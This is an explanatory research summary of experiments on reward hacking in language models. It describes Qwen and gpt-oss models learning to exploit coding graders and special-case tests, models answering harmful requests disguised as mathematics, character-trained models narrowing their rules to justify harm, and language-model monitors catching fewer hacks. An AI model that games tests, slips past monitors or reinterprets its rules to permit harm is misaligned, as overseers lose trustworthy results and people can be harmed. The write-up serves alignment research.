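If reinforcement learning readily produced a general drive for reward, a model that learned to exploit one grader should soon exploit others. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained Qwen models on them. The models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to the next. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried it over much more readily in separate experiments with supervised fine-tuning.

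Meinke's toy model depends heavily on this kind of transfer, so the two families of models could respond quite differently to the same collection of graders. The comparison within EleutherAI's work is inexact because fine-tuning on examples shows the model what hacking looks like, while in reinforcement learning the model has to discover hacking itself.

Even in gpt-oss, hacking can stay mostly confined to tasks like those it was learned on. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable tests. They then tested it on new coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack or a special case can pass. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these problems. It rose only slightly on a second set, based on repairs to real software, and on short writing tasks with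 exploitable scoring. The model also showed almost no sign of becoming broadly hostile or harmful.

Narrow hacking doesn't rule out reward-seeking, and gpt-oss-20b already exploited the writing tasks often before this training, so the rate had less room to rise. Khursheed and colleagues didn't measure the grader gap, so it's unclear whether their model learned a coding habit, a broader tendency to target graders, or some of both.

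### Earlier character training under opposing rewards

They mainly wanted to find out whether a model with a well-established character would resist such rewards. They gave gpt-oss-20b a written constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two are easy to measure because the original model has no such preferences. Training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers, then reinforcement learning with a reward for following the constitution. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and they complied less often with harmful requests disguised as mathematics.

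The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. One experiment used harmful requests in two forms, plain and rewritten as mathematics problems. A judge rewarded full answers to the rewritten requests, while the training penalised answers to the plain ones. The model therefore learned from two conflicting reward functions, and the form of the prompt always indicated which one applied.

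Without character training, the rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. It rose somewhat for requests disguised as code and barely at all for requests set in a story or written plainly. The model had mostly learned to respond to one cue and, to a lesser extent, to similar ones. The character-trained models reached 60% after the same 60 steps and had nearly caught up after 120. Character training without the rule against harm slowed the rise about as much, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

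The character-trained models still remembered their constitution, but before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that its rules didn't cover the request, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. A model can reason this way without thinking about a grader. The reward strengthened whatever reasoning led to an answer, and for a model with firm rules, the easiest way to reach an answer was apparently to interpret those rules more narrowly.

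In the second experiment, the character-trained models learned to hack in the exploitable coding environments despite their rule against gaming evaluations. Language-model monitors also caught fewer of their hacks than of the original model's on the second set of coding problems. But on the writing tasks, which differ greatly from the training environments, the character-trained models still hacked only about half as often as the original model. Their honesty also held up better after the training on harmful requests. The effects of earlier training seem to last longest where the new reward doesn't discourage them.

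The reason the constitution gave for its rules made little difference. One version gave no reason, another appealed to the constitution's own authority, and a third derived the rules from America's interests. But the study ran character training only once per version, on a single small model, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Khursheed and colleagues also tried to protect the model's character by mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of each training step, and rewarding answers that followed it. Hacking on the coding problems did not fall. The questions came in single-turn conversations and the hacking took place in long coding sessions, so the model could easily tell them apart and earn a high reward from both by following the constitution in one and hacking in the other. Developers who add graders for good conduct may have the same problem unless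 those graders also score the kinds of task where misconduct earns reward. The test was severe, though, because every coding environment was exploitable. The pressure against the model's character would be much weaker in a mixture where most graders are sound.
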